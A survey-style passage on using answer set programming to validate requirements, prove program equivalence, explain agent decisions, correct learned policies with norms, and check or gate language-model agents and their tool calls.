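Designers can also run these checks before the system exists. In *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus*, Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024) applied ASP to the requirements for a patient-controlled analgesia pump. The pump delivers painkillers into the bloodstream at a low basal rate, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. The US Food and Drug Administration had commissioned the specification as a realistic public example.

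Vašíček and colleagues translated the core requirements by hand into the event calculus, a notation in which events start and end fluents. They chose it because its rules stay close to the English sentences. They ran the model in s(CASP), an ASP system that works backwards from a query without grounding the program, so it can treat time and drug volume as continuous quantities. A preliminary clingo model took close to an hour on a machine with 64 GB of memory, even with coarse time steps and small ranges of values. The s(CASP) model handled the same scenarios in about five minutes with 50 MB.

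They began by replaying the specification's own use cases and found that parts of the document contradict each other:

- One section says that an alarm should sound if the flow is too fast for more than 10 seconds. Another says one minute.
- One section expects the pump to stop after this alarm. A table elsewhere tells it to switch to a minimal rate that keeps the vein open.

The next check was whether the patient could ever receive more than the maximum dose, set in the test at two and a half boluses in any four hours. Under the requirements, the pump must refuse a bolus that would make the total over the past four hours too high. When boluses were requested at minutes 300, 340 and 380, the pump refused the third and there was no overdose, but with requests at minutes 100, 140 and 180, the patient received too much between minutes 295 and 340.

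The cause is that the specification has no requirement limiting the basal flow. The pump starts at minute 60, so in the early case the four-hour window still includes time before the pump was on, which leaves room for all three boluses. As the window moves forward, that drug-free period drops out while the basal flow continues. The specification's writers confirmed that they had omitted the limit by accident.

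Vašíček and colleagues admit that they were lucky to pick request times that revealed the fault. They therefore also let the solver choose the dose limit and the length of the window, fixing only the sequence of events. In 38 minutes, the solver found an overdose in the specification's ordinary use case for a single bolus. After they added the missing requirement, the same search found none. They note that this doesn't prove the pump safe, because another sequence of events might still lead to an overdose.

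This is good evidence that the method finds important faults, even in a document that specialists had written carefully. Applying the method took considerable skill, however, because s(CASP) often fails to stop. A follow-up by Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2026), *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming*, explains why with the example of a bank that charges a single fee when an account falls below a minimum. After a withdrawal at time 20, the balance is too low at every moment later than 20, but there is no earliest such moment, so the solver keeps searching for an earlier charge and never finishes. One remedy is to charge the fee after a small fixed delay. Newer versions of s(CASP) can also detect the pattern and stop with a warning.

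*Knowledge-Assisted Reasoning of Model-Augmented System Requirements with Event Calculus* (Hall, Varanasi and colleagues, 2021) applies the same approach to an altitude alerting system for aircraft. *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP* (2026) proposes a different solver for the event calculus and leaves real specifications, such as the pump's, to future work.

### Checking the ASP program itself

All these results depend on the program that produces them, so a designer who rewrites the robot's norms to make them shorter or faster may want to know that their meaning is the same. Comparing the answer sets of the two versions isn't enough. For example, the one-line programs `forbidden.` and `forbidden :- not urgent.` both have the single answer set {`forbidden`}, but if the designer adds the fact `urgent.` to each, only the first still yields `forbidden`.

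Two programs are *strongly equivalent* if they have the same answer sets whatever rules one adds to both. A designer can then replace one with the other inside any larger program without changing its answer sets. For programs without variables, there is a finite test for strong equivalence, even though the definition covers infinitely many possible additions. The test uses pairs (H, T) of sets of atoms, where H is a subset of T. A pair satisfies a program if T satisfies all the rules and H satisfies the reduct with respect to T. Two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when the same pairs satisfy both. The underlying logic is called *here-and-there*.

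A small proof shows how the test works. Suppose the robot may stop in the ward and in the lab, and if it stops in the ward it must also stop in the lab. Both versions of the program begin with `{ stop(ward) }.` and `{ stop(lab) }.`, and they differ in the last line:

```
stop(lab) :- stop(ward).              % version 1
:- stop(ward), not stop(lab).         % version 2
```

If a pair (H, T) satisfies the choice rules and T contains `stop(ward)`, then H must contain it too, because the choice rule puts that atom into the reduct as a fact. The same holds for `stop(lab)`, so H and T contain the same stop atoms. For such pairs, the last line of each version excludes exactly the case in which the robot stops in the ward and not in the lab. The same pairs therefore satisfy both programs, so the programs are strongly equivalent.

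This argument depends on the choice rules. Without them, the rule `stop(lab) :- stop(ward).` can make the robot stop in the lab, whereas the constraint can only discard answer sets.

The tool anthem automates such proofs for programs with variables. *Anthem 2.0* (Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes its latest version. Anthem translates both programs into classical logic, with one copy of each predicate for H and another for T, and passes the resulting formulas to Vampire, an automatic theorem prover. In one test case, anthem proves a general form of the result above, about a relation that must be transitive, in about a tenth of a second.

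Strong equivalence is often stricter than a designer needs. If the hospital only cares which moves the norms forbid, it doesn't matter if two versions use different helper atoms. Anthem can also prove *external equivalence*, which requires only that the programs give the same output for every permitted input. The designer lists the inputs, the outputs and any assumptions in a file called a user guide. Anthem can similarly compare a program with a specification in classical logic.

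The most relevant result for agents is Anthem's proof that two programs that encode the law of inertia differently are externally equivalent for *every* horizon. A search at a fixed horizon could not prove this. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Anthem couldn't find it unaided within five minutes, but once Fandinno and colleagues supplied one lemma, it took 37 seconds on two processor cores and 8 seconds on eight.

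Anthem still has limits that exclude many of the programs described so far:

- It accepts basic rules, simple choice rules and constraints, but not counting or sums. It therefore can't process the planner's rule that the robot takes exactly one action per step in its usual form. *Deductive Systems for Logic Programs with Counting* (2025) works on proofs for such programs.
- It checks external equivalence automatically only if no predicate depends on itself through a chain of positive conditions. The rule that computes which rooms the robot can reach breaks this condition, because it derives `reach` from `reach`. Planning programs with inertia break it too, because they derive `holds` from `holds`, but many of them meet a weaker condition. The designer has to prove that by hand and then switch off anthem's check.
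- If anthem fails to find a proof, the programs may still be equivalent. It doesn't produce a counterexample.

### Trusting the solver

Anthem's proofs cover a program's meaning but not how a particular grounder and solver run it, so an error in clingo could still produce a wrong result for a program that anthem has proved correct.

The risk depends on the solver's result. If it reports a violation, the designer can check the answer set independently. For a program without disjunction, this means computing the reduct and applying its rules, which takes little time and needs only a short program. The designer can also replay the trajectory in a simulator or on the robot.

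A safety claim depends on the solver's report that no answer set exists, but that report gives the user nothing to inspect. Solvers for propositional satisfiability address this by writing out a proof that a much simpler program can check step by step. ASP-DRUPE is a similar proof format for ASP. Such a proof covers the search but not the grounding, so a mistake in replacing the variables could still go unnoticed.

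Where no proof is available, a designer can run the same program on a second solver that shares little code with the first. It is also worth putting a known violation back into the robot's action policy, because a check that no longer finds it can't be trusted. Both precautions would catch many errors, but neither proves that the solver is correct.

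## Explaining why the agent acted

A check can prove that the hospital robot never enters the ward during rounds, but a nurse who sees it set off in the other direction may still want to know why. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, calls ASP inherently attractive for explanation because it works with explicit rules. That argument can conflate three separate claims: that people can read the rules, that software can trace a conclusion to the rules behind it, and that people understand the trace.

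Single rules are usually readable. For example, the ban on entering the ward fits on one line, and most people could follow it after a short introduction. But a readable rule can still be wrong, like the norm that let a colonel command any mission. A rule's effect also depends on the rest of the program, which has no order of execution for a reader to follow. One of the programs described below encodes nearly 80 pages of medical rules, and few doctors could work out its advice for a patient by reading it.

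### Justifying a conclusion

A *justification* shows how a conclusion follows from the rules. Suppose the hospital adds two ways for a sample to count as urgent: it has a red label, or a doctor has called about it.

```
rounds.
forbidden :- rounds, not urgent.
urgent :- red_label.
urgent :- call, doctor.
```

Justifying `forbidden` means finding a rule that has it as its head and whose body holds. The only such rule requires `rounds` and `not urgent`. The atom `rounds` is a fact, so it needs no further justification.

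Explaining why no sample is urgent takes more work, because the explanation must show that *every* rule for `urgent` fails. The first fails because nothing establishes a red label. The second fails because it needs both a call and a doctor, and nobody has called.

The system s(CASP) turns this reasoning into extra rules, called *dual rules*, which define when an atom is absent. With simplified names, the dual rules for `urgent` are:

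```
not urgent   :- not urgent_1, not urgent_2.
not urgent_1 :- not red_label.
not urgent_2 :- not call.
not urgent_2 :- call, not doctor.
```

The last line repeats `call` so that the system doesn't give two justifications when both conditions are missing. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, describe how s(CASP) then puts the proof into English. If the designer supplies a phrase for each atom, the result looks roughly like this:

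```
entry to the ward is forbidden, because
    the doctors are on their rounds, and
    there is no evidence that the sample is urgent, because
        there is no evidence that it has a red label, and
        there is no evidence that anyone has called about it.
```

In s(CASP)'s explanations, "there is no evidence that" marks default negation and "it is not the case that" marks strong negation. A careful reader can therefore see which steps rest on missing information. This explanation would look the same if the label scanner were broken, but it would at least direct the reader to the label.

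### s(CASP) and xclingo

As in the infusion pump study, s(CASP) works backwards from a query, such as `?- forbidden.`, without grounding the program. It explores only the parts needed to answer the query and check the program's constraints, and the justification is the successful path of that search. Hall and colleagues list the lack of justifications as one drawback of using conventional solvers for requirements studies. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) applies s(CASP) to deciding whether a drone is ready to fly.

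Arias and colleagues tested the justifications on the program with 80 pages of rules, which recommends treatments for chronic heart failure. When they asked why it had chosen an ACE inhibitor, the explanation listed the patient's diagnosis and measurements. It also included the lack of evidence of a history of angioedema, a kind of swelling that makes the drug dangerous. A doctor who knows of such a history can see at once that the record is incomplete. Producing the justification added at most 15% to the running time.

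The tool xclingo starts from the answer sets that clingo computes. Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020), in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, let the programmer attach text to rules and atoms in comments, which ordinary solvers ignore:

```
%!trace {"The doctors are on their rounds"} rounds.

%!trace_rule {"The robot may not enter the ward"}
forbidden :- rounds, not urgent.

%!show_trace forbidden.
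```

The explanation of `forbidden` is then a short tree with "The robot may not enter the ward" at the top and "The doctors are on their rounds" below it. The tree leaves out any step that the programmer hasn't attached text to, such as the inertia rule.

The explanation also doesn't mention that there was no urgent sample, because xclingo never includes default negation in its explanations. Cabalar and colleagues have a good reason for leaving it out. If a lamp stays off for 20 steps, a full justification would list every combination of actions that could have turned it on but didn't. The omission is more serious for norms with exceptions, since the nurse may need to know that a red label would have let the robot in.

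s(CASP) took 0.35 seconds on the query about the ACE inhibitor, while xclingo took 1 minute 53 seconds. The comparison comes from s(CASP)'s developers, and the two systems didn't do quite the same work. The program has 1,024 answer sets because it may or may not select treatments unrelated to the query. xclingo worked through all of them, while s(CASP) needed only one partial answer set.

In both tools, a person writes the text, and neither tool checks that it matches the rule. If someone attached the sentence "A colonel may command a mission they authorised" to the faulty norm, the explanation would show the intended rule while the program applied a different one.

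### Why an optimal plan is harder to explain

During rounds, the robot's planner sends it through the hall and the store. A trace of the first move, `occ(go(hall),0)`, ends at the choice rule that lets the robot take any one action per step. That rule would also justify moving to the ward. A trace of the robot's arrival in the lab lists the moves that brought it there, which shows that the plan works but not why the planner preferred it. The reason depends on the plans that the solver rejected, which aren't in the answer set.

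Eiter and colleagues list six kinds of question about an ASP program that existing methods can answer. Only "Why is this answer set optimal?" has no method of its own, but it can be turned into another question. Suppose the program minimises violations at priority level 2 and moves at level 1, and the lawful route has 0 violations and 3 moves. One adds a constraint that requires 0 violations and fewer than 3 moves, then asks why the program has no answer set.

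Debugging tools can answer that by finding a minimal set of rules that can't all hold together. For the robot, the set would include rules about doors, movement, the goal and the ban. The nurse would rather hear that every other route goes through the ward. Eiter and colleagues compare this kind of hidden fact to a lemma in a proof, and suggest that revealing it could be an adequate explanation for users who know the subject well enough. But nobody yet knows how to derive such facts.

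Tool support is also limited. According to the same survey, s(CASP) accepts neither choice rules nor weak constraints, and xclingo accepts choice rules but not weak constraints. The only tool in its comparison that accepts weak constraints is a debugger, which looks for ways to restore a missing answer set and doesn't explain costs.

### Forcing the alternative

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) treats such questions as having the form "Why P rather than Q?", following the philosopher Peter Lipton. If a program classifies an animal as a bee and someone expected a fly, the explanation can be just that the animal has four wings instead of two, without the full list of features that make it a bee.

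Merhout and Inclezan used this idea in July 2026 to explain plans and schedules that an ASP program chose by minimising penalties. Their method has four steps, shown here for the question "Why did the robot go through the hall?"

1. The user picks the question from a template, and a Python program turns it into a constraint that rules out what happened: `:- occ(go(hall),T).`
2. The solver runs again. With three steps available, the only remaining plans are the three that go through the ward.
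3. The program looks for `add_penalty` atoms in the new answer set and finds one for the norm `ban`, worth 3 points.
4. It looks up the English sentence stored with that norm and inserts it into a template.

The nurse then reads something like "If the robot had not gone through the hall, it would have broken the rule that robots must not enter the ward during rounds." The explanation can include the specific rule because each penalty is attached to a labelled norm. Tummala and Inclezan point out that with ordinary weak constraints, it would be hard to tell which rule had been broken.

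A list of new penalties doesn't always explain the robot's choice. Outside rounds, the robot takes the ward route because it is shorter. If a nurse asks why it didn't use the hall, the program would also have to compare the number of moves, because the forced alternative breaks no norm. If the original plan already breaks a norm, the alternative may include some of the same penalties, and only the difference between the two plans explains the choice.

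Another problem is that if a hard constraint keeps the robot out of a quarantined ward, forcing the robot to enter leaves no answer set and therefore no penalties to examine. *Explanation Generation for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Path Finding with Optimal Resource Utilization* (2020) describes an earlier method, for teams of robots, that avoids this. When a user asks why a problem has no solution, the method replaces the hard constraints with weak ones, solves the problem again and reports which constraints the new solution violates. It handles 14 types of question, most of them about why a robot waits, recharges or visits a place.

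### Explaining a nurse's schedule

Merhout and Inclezan's main example is their nurse scheduler, which has 20 norms. One forbids understaffing, another normally requires a nurse's two weekly days off to be consecutive, and the other 18 state the preferences of particular nurses.

The first question was why a nurse called Zelda had 3 February off. When that day off was ruled out, the solver returned a schedule that incurred a penalty under the norm that her first day off should be a Saturday. The program reported that norm as the reason for the day off.

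The second question was why another nurse, Howard, did not have the day shift on 8 February. He had no preferences, so the solver had to look for a schedule that gave him the shift without going against anyone else's preferences. This search hit the five-second timeout. In the last schedule it found, a nurse named Yanni worked the night shift although she preferred days. The explanation was that if Howard had the day shift, "all possible schedules would violate policies", with a note that other schedules might violate different policies.

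The solver had not established this, because a schedule without violations could still exist. To justify the sentence, the program could forbid all penalties with a hard constraint, and the solver would then have to show that no answer set remains. If that search also timed out, the explanation should state only that the program had found no better schedule so far.

### Whether people understand the explanations

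Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Converted from percentages, the answers were:

| Answer | Zelda's day off | Howard's shift |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation made sense | 9 | 9 |
| It made sense after rereading | 2 | 3 |
| It did not make sense | 1 | 0 |
| Own understanding rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Right amount of information | 8 | 7 |
| Too little information | 3 | 5 |
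| Too much information | 1 | 0 |

The results are encouraging for a first version, but they support only a modest conclusion. Even if the 12 people were a random sample, 9 out of 12 would be compatible with a true share from about 43% to 95%. The paper doesn't describe who the participants were or whether any had worked as nurses. It also didn't compare these explanations with another kind, such as a plain list of the norms.

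The survey also asked people to rate their own understanding but did not test it. Ten of the 12 gave themselves a 4 or 5 for the explanation of Howard's shift, although the explanation's main claim was unproven. A better test would ask readers to predict what the scheduler would do if Yanni changed her preference. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a study of explanations for plans, shows that larger studies are practical. It randomly assigned 131 people to two groups and paid them a bonus based on the quality of the plan they achieved.

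Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested how well 99 participants classified new cases after seeing explanations derived from xclingo. For example, participants saw two slow-growing cacti, each with an explanation of why it counted as slow-growing, and then classified six new cacti without help. They did the same for flowers and mushrooms. One group saw full traces. The others saw traces that merged details with the same effect, such as "water or mud" for a plant's habitat, left out details that made no difference, or did both.

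People who saw merged details made significantly fewer errors than those who saw full traces, whether or not irrelevant details were also left out. The group with both changes was also faster. Leaving out irrelevant details alone did not significantly improve accuracy. These effects need replication, because the groups ranged from 15 to 44 people and the overall effect on accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

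Neither participants' confidence nor their ratings of how useful the explanations were differed significantly between the groups, so a survey like the one about the nurses would not have shown the improvement.

### Long proofs and short summaries

One could object that a program with thousands of rules, or a proof tree several pages long, is as opaque to most people as a neural network. Developers of the tools largely agree that size is a problem. Cabalar and colleagues acknowledge that large explanations are hard to read and of little use to a person.

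There may also be too many explanations. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2023), which presents the theory behind newer versions of xclingo, describes a chain of firing squads in which a shot from either of two riflemen prompts the next squad to fire. The program has only one answer set, but with *n* squads it has 2<sup>*n*</sup> explanations, more than a million for 20 squads. Cabalar and Muñiz use a second ASP program to generate the explanations, so a user can ask for one or for the best by some criterion.

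A single explanation can mislead, however. If the ward is under quarantine during rounds, the robot is banned from entering for two independent reasons. A nurse who reads only about the rounds will expect the robot to enter when they end.

Summaries help, and some come with a guarantee. Saribatur and colleagues call details irrelevant if removing or merging them doesn't affect the results for a chosen set of cases. In symbols, let *m* be the operation that removes or merges atoms, and let AS(*P*) be the answer sets of a program *P*. For every case *F* in the set,

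*m*(AS(*P* ∪ *F*)) = AS(*m*(*P*) ∪ *m*(*F*)).

Solving the summarised program must give the same result as solving the original and then summarising its answer sets. This is guaranteed only for the chosen cases. If those cases all occur during rounds, the condition `rounds` is irrelevant and can be left out. The explanation is then "entry is forbidden because there is no evidence that the sample is urgent", which would be wrong for an evening delivery outside rounds.

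Language models could make explanations easier to read. Eiter and colleagues mention preliminary work in which a language model interprets the user's question and translates the conflicting rules into English. This could spare users from learning ASP, but a fluent translation may drop a condition or add a reason that isn't in the proof. The fixed templates in s(CASP) and the nurse scheduler produce clumsier text, but they always turn the same proof into the same sentences. A sensible compromise is to show the model's version with a link to the formal trace.

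These replies answer part of the objection. A long trace may be unreadable as a whole, but an engineer can check any single step, and a program can check them all. Neither check helps a nurse who has ten seconds to decide whether to let the robot continue, and she needs a good summary more than a proof.

### Where the trace ends

When an agent acts on the conclusions of an ASP program, a correct trace shows that a conclusion follows from particular facts and rules. It usually doesn't record how the solver found the answer, and Eiter and colleagues note that most methods reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. This matters little for judging the robot's norms, where the question is whether the rules support the conclusion. It matters more that the robot follows the program. If an engineer has overridden the planner, the trace will still explain the plan but not the robot's movements.

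A trace also stops at the program's facts. Suppose a neural network reports doctors in a camera image of the ward, and the program adds `rounds` as a fact. The justification for the ban then ends with "the doctors are on their rounds". An investigator can see that the decision depended on the network's report and check that next, but the justification can't show which part of the image led to the report or whether the network misclassified visitors as doctors.

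A trace can cover the predictions of some learned models. *Explainable Machine Larning for liver transplantation* (2021) starts from a decision tree, a learned model that makes a prediction by applying a series of simple tests to a case. A program translates the tree into ASP rules with xclingo annotations, and xclingo can then list the conditions that led to each prediction. The trace covers the whole prediction because the tree is already a set of rules, but the trace doesn't show that those conditions cause the medical outcome.

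A large neural network cannot be translated so directly. If such a network also chooses the robot's moves, the ASP program can explain why entering the ward breaks a norm, but not why the network chose to enter.

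## Applying answer set programs to learned agents and language models

The agents described so far follow plans or action policies that people can write as rules. Many agents instead learn what to do from experience or data, and what they have learned is hard to translate into ASP. A designer can still correct such an agent from outside, using an ASP program that contains the norms and a model of the agent's surroundings. The learned component proposes actions, and the program selects the action the agent takes.

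### Correcting a learned action policy

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A common method, Q-learning, estimates the total reward Q(*s*,*a*) that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*. In each state, the trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

If a new norm comes into force after an agent has been trained, the usual remedy is to retrain it, which can take too long if it is already in use. Adam and Eiter give the example of a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Their framework lets an agent keep working until someone has trained a better action policy. At each step, an ASP program receives the agent's observations and the learned ranking of its actions. The program plans *k* steps ahead, and the agent takes the first action of the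 best plan.

Suppose the hospital robot has learned to reach the lab through the ward, and the hospital then forbids it to be in the ward during rounds. Two weak constraints added to the earlier planner would correct it:

```
:~ holds(in(robot,ward),T), rounds(T). [1@2,T]
:~ occ(A,T), holds(in(robot,R),T), rank(R,A,N). [N@1,T]
```

The first line adds a penalty for each step that the robot spends in the ward during rounds. The second adds a penalty, at a lower priority level, for each departure from the robot's learned preferences. The fact `rank(depot,go(ward),0)` makes going to the ward the most preferred action in the depot, while going to the hall has rank 1 and waiting has rank 2. During rounds, the best plan is to go to the hall, and from there the robot can follow its learned preferences to the store and the lab. Outside rounds, the first line has no effect and the robot goes through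 the ward as before.

Adam and Eiter define the correction for surroundings that can also change unpredictably. If *p*(*s*) is the penalty for violating the norm in state *s*, the new action policy should minimise

max<sub>σ</sub> ( *p*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *p*(*s*<sub>k</sub>) ),

where σ ranges over every trajectory that could follow. The program therefore judges a plan by its worst case, which it computes by saturation if the surroundings can move. Among plans with the same worst case, it prefers those closest to the learned ranking.

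Minimising violations first can leave an agent stuck, because standing still often breaks no norm. In their experiments, Adam and Eiter instead combine rewards and penalties, and set the penalty for a violation higher than the reward for any single action. They also penalise plans that return to an earlier state. Without this penalty, a robot that had just avoided the ward might turn back in the hall, because the ward route is still higher in its learned ranking, and then avoid the ward again.

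The program also has to be fast enough to run at every step. Adam and Eiter include only the part of the world within a radius *r* of the agent, and they ground the program only once, at the start. They also split each position into a row and a column so that rules can compare one coordinate at a time. On a 100-by-100 grid, a rule that compares the positions of two moving objects would have 100 million instances per time step, while a rule that compares only their columns has 10,000.

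### Results in two games and a network

The first game is Pac-Man, in which the player's character collects food in a maze and earns 200 points for each ghost it eats. Adam and Eiter took a character that had learned to play for points and added a norm against eating ghosts. These are averages over 1,000 games on the largest map:

| Action policy | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
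| Learned policy alone | 2.28 | 81% | 2581 |
| Corrected, *r* = 3, *k* = 1 | 0.07 | 76% | 2014 |
| Corrected, *r* = 3, *k* = 6 | 0.05 | 83% | 2120 |
| Corrected, *r* = 5, *k* = 1 | 0.09 | 78% | 2023 |
| Corrected, *r* = 5, *k* = 6 | 0.03 | 88% | 2212 |

The norm itself explains most of the lower score. The corrected policies scored between 369 and 567 points less than the original, and 2.28 ghosts at 200 points each are worth 456 points. Each correction took at most 54 milliseconds on average.

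The second is the garden game described earlier, in which the agent must not kill plants or frogs on its way across a 100-by-100 grid:

| Action policy | Killed per game, plants only | Killed per game, plants and frogs | Time per step with frogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 11.2 | 6.8 | 0.05 seconds |
| Corrected, *r* = 3, *k* = 1 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 seconds |
| Corrected, *r* = 3, *k* = 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 seconds |
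| Corrected, *r* = 5, *k* = 6 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 6.5 seconds |

The wider window saved more plants when there were only plants. With frogs, it saved none on balance, although each step took more than four times as long. A designer would therefore have to tune *r* and *k* for each domain. Carrying out two steps of each plan before replanning roughly halved the average time and barely changed the number of violations.

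In the third test, which didn't involve learning, Adam and Eiter applied the same correction to a router that normally deletes whichever stored item has gone unused for longest. Their norms forbade it to keep news for too long or delete government content too soon. Over five simulated scenarios, violations of the news norm fell from 5,290 to 370 and violations of the government content norm fell from 287 to 88. All 88 came from a scenario with so many requests for government content that the router couldn't store it all.

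### Looking one step ahead or several

In 2022, Neufeld and others published a simpler correction method, in which a supervisor checks each action the learned policy proposes and blocks any that would break a norm. Adam and Eiter point out that this amounts to their framework with *k* = 1, so the *k* = 1 rows show roughly what such a supervisor can achieve.

In Pac-Man, looking one step ahead prevented almost all violations, and looking further ahead mainly helped the character win. In the garden game, looking one step ahead prevented only about half of the deaths. A supervisor that looks only one step ahead can let an agent into a position from which every later action breaks a norm. For example, if the ward's doors lock one step before the doctors arrive, a one-step supervisor lets the robot in because rounds have not started, and the robot is locked in the ward when they begin. A planner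 that looks two steps ahead sends the robot through the hall instead.

These experiments are good evidence that a short ASP program can enforce a new norm on an existing agent with little loss of performance. But the program had the exact position and possible moves of every nearby ghost and frog, information that a robot with a camera would not have. The framework also needs a ranking of the agent's actions, which Q-learning supplies, and a model of what each action does, which someone has to write.

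### Language models as ASP programmers

Large language models could take over some of the work of writing ASP programs. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had five models write ASP programs to solve problems stated in English. The solver clingo ran each program and returned its answer sets or error messages. The model then either accepted the result or revised the program, up to a fixed number of times. The models received the same instructions and short guide to ASP for every problem, but no worked examples of the task.

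The 1,000 problems came from six benchmarks:

- two sets of logic grid puzzles, in which one works out from clues who lives where or owns what;
- unusual variants of sudoku;
- planning problems about stacking blocks, with the actions given misleading names;
- questions about default rules with exceptions, under both cautious and brave reasoning;
- questions about contradictory rules with stated preferences between them.

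The models were right 51.3% of the time on average when they answered directly. Average accuracy rose only to 54.6% when they wrote an ASP program without revising it, but to 78.0% when they revised the program. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 93.9%. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

ASP brought no such gain on the benchmark most like a robot's norms, which has contradictory rules and preferences. The models scored 84.7% without ASP and 82.4% with it. Ishay and Lee suggest that a model can follow the preferences step by step because the questions state them explicitly. They also mention that the models may have seen this benchmark in training.

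ASP helped much more on the questions about default rules. The models scored about 35% on these, barely better than guessing, when they wrote for an SMT solver, which uses classical logic. With ASP they scored 93% under cautious reasoning and 84% under brave reasoning, even without the guide. On most of the puzzles and planning problems, the SMT versions did better than ASP without the guide.

Ishay and Lee also classified the faulty programs that the four stronger models wrote for the grid puzzles and sudoku:

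| Fault in the final program | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 360 | 18 |
| Ran out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Answer set found, but wrong | 117 | 127 |
| No answer set | 116 | 104 |

Revision removed nearly all the syntax errors, but the number of programs that ran but encoded the wrong meaning hardly changed. Some of these programs probably had syntax errors at first, which hid the mistake in meaning. The model can use a message such as "unsafe variable" to work out what to correct, but nothing in a wrong answer set shows that it is wrong.

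Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% were also wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3, the weakest model. The researchers could count these mistakes because the problems have known answers, but a hospital that asks a model to formalise its norms has no known answers to check against.

A long guide to ASP helped less than a short one. On the puzzles and planning problems, average accuracy was 61% without a guide, 70% with the long guide of 22,000 tokens (units of text about as long as a short word) and 73% with the short guide of 2,600. In the stronger models' programs, the number of missing constraints rose from 46 to 66 with the long guide and fell to 32 with the short one. Missing constraints are especially dangerous in a norm policy, because a program that lacks a prohibition still runs and allows what the prohibition would have forbidden.

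### Checking what an agent says it believes

In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) use clingo to check the stated beliefs of language-model agents before they act. Three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city, whose health declines if supplies run low. In some versions of the test, each agent states its beliefs about its location, its stock and the districts' needs. The system translates these statements into ASP, and clingo checks whether they are consistent with one another and with the simulation's rules. If they aren't, the system finds a minimal set of conflicting statements, explains the conflict in English and prompts the agent to try again, up to three times.

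GPT-4o did well with or without the extra steps. GPT-3.5 improved when it wrote down both its own beliefs and its expectations about the other agents. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did better with the expectations alone and worse once the belief check was added. Every agent that wrote down its beliefs also had them checked, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the solver from the effect of the writing. The models are also old by now.

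Even a perfect consistency check can miss false beliefs. If the hospital robot states that it is in both the depot and the lab, the solver finds the contradiction. But if it states only that it is in the lab when it is in the ward, its beliefs are consistent and the check passes. To catch that mistake, the program needs facts from a source other than the agent, such as a door sensor.

### Authorising an agent's tools

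Many language-model agents act through *tools*, which are programs that read files, query databases or send messages. A tool from an outside supplier can do something harmful that its description doesn't mention, and two harmless tools can be dangerous together. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, use ASP both to decide which tools to admit and to authorise each call. In the hospital, a rule of the second kind might be:

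```
block(C) :- call(C,T), sends_out(T), earlier(D,C),
            call(D,S), reads(S,patient_records).
```

It blocks a call to a tool that sends data outside the hospital if an earlier call used a tool that reads patient records, even though each call could be acceptable alone. Ravindran and Deochake give a similar example in which an agent queries a database and then updates a project on GitHub.

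They tested admission on 16 tools, half altered to behave maliciously. The program took its facts from each tool's description, system calls and effects in a test environment. It rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. When they added an analysis of the source code, it rejected seven malicious tools but also two harmless ones, because a harmless administrative tool can have the same powers as a malicious one. The program never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions.

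Ravindran and Deochake tested call authorisation on 20 scenarios, comparing the ASP rules with handwritten Python code and with a language model that had the same policy in its prompt. All three decided every scenario correctly. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so perfect scores are weak evidence of how well any version would work in practice. Without the explicit rules in its prompt, the language model got five of the 20 wrong, and the Python code allowed four dangerous sequences without its rules about combinations of calls.

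ASP was therefore no more accurate than the alternatives in this test. Its advantages are that its rules give the same result every time and a person can inspect them, although a wrong rule or a missing exception also repeats the same error every time.

Little other work applies ASP to tool-using agents. Ravindran and Deochake believe theirs is the first framework to use ASP for both admission and authorisation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents, and its classification of methods has no category for ASP. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that other researchers have built gates for tool calls by other means, including ordinary code and constraints for SMT solvers.

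### When the translation is wrong

A solver works with the program it receives, whether or not that program expresses what its author meant. Suppose a nurse tells a language model that the robot must stay out of the ward during rounds unless the sample is urgent, and the model writes:

```
:- occ(go(ward),T), rounds, -urgent.
```

The line should use `not urgent` instead of `-urgent`. Because `-urgent` is strong negation, the robot will usually be free to enter if samples usually arrive with no information about urgency. The line runs without errors, and a quick reader might approve it.

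Formal verification need not reveal the mistake. If the same model also writes the check, it may define a violation with the same condition:

```
bad(T) :- occ(go(ward),T), rounds, -urgent.
```

The search for a violation then finds no answer set. This proves that the robot never enters with a sample known to be routine, which isn't what the nurse asked for.

The best-known measurement of such errors is for a different language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard input language for planners. *Planetarium* (2024) tested how well language models translate English descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. GPT-4o's translations were valid and seemed correct in 94.4% of cases, but only 24.8% were actually correct. Dantas and colleagues report that the best model trained specially for the task reached 34.2%.

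These figures are lower than Ishay and Lee's partly because *Planetarium* compares each translation with a correct one, while Ishay and Lee score the answer that a program produces. A program with a missing rule can still give the right answer to one puzzle. A norm policy has to be right in situations its writers did not foresee, so *Planetarium*'s stricter measure is closer to what a hospital needs.

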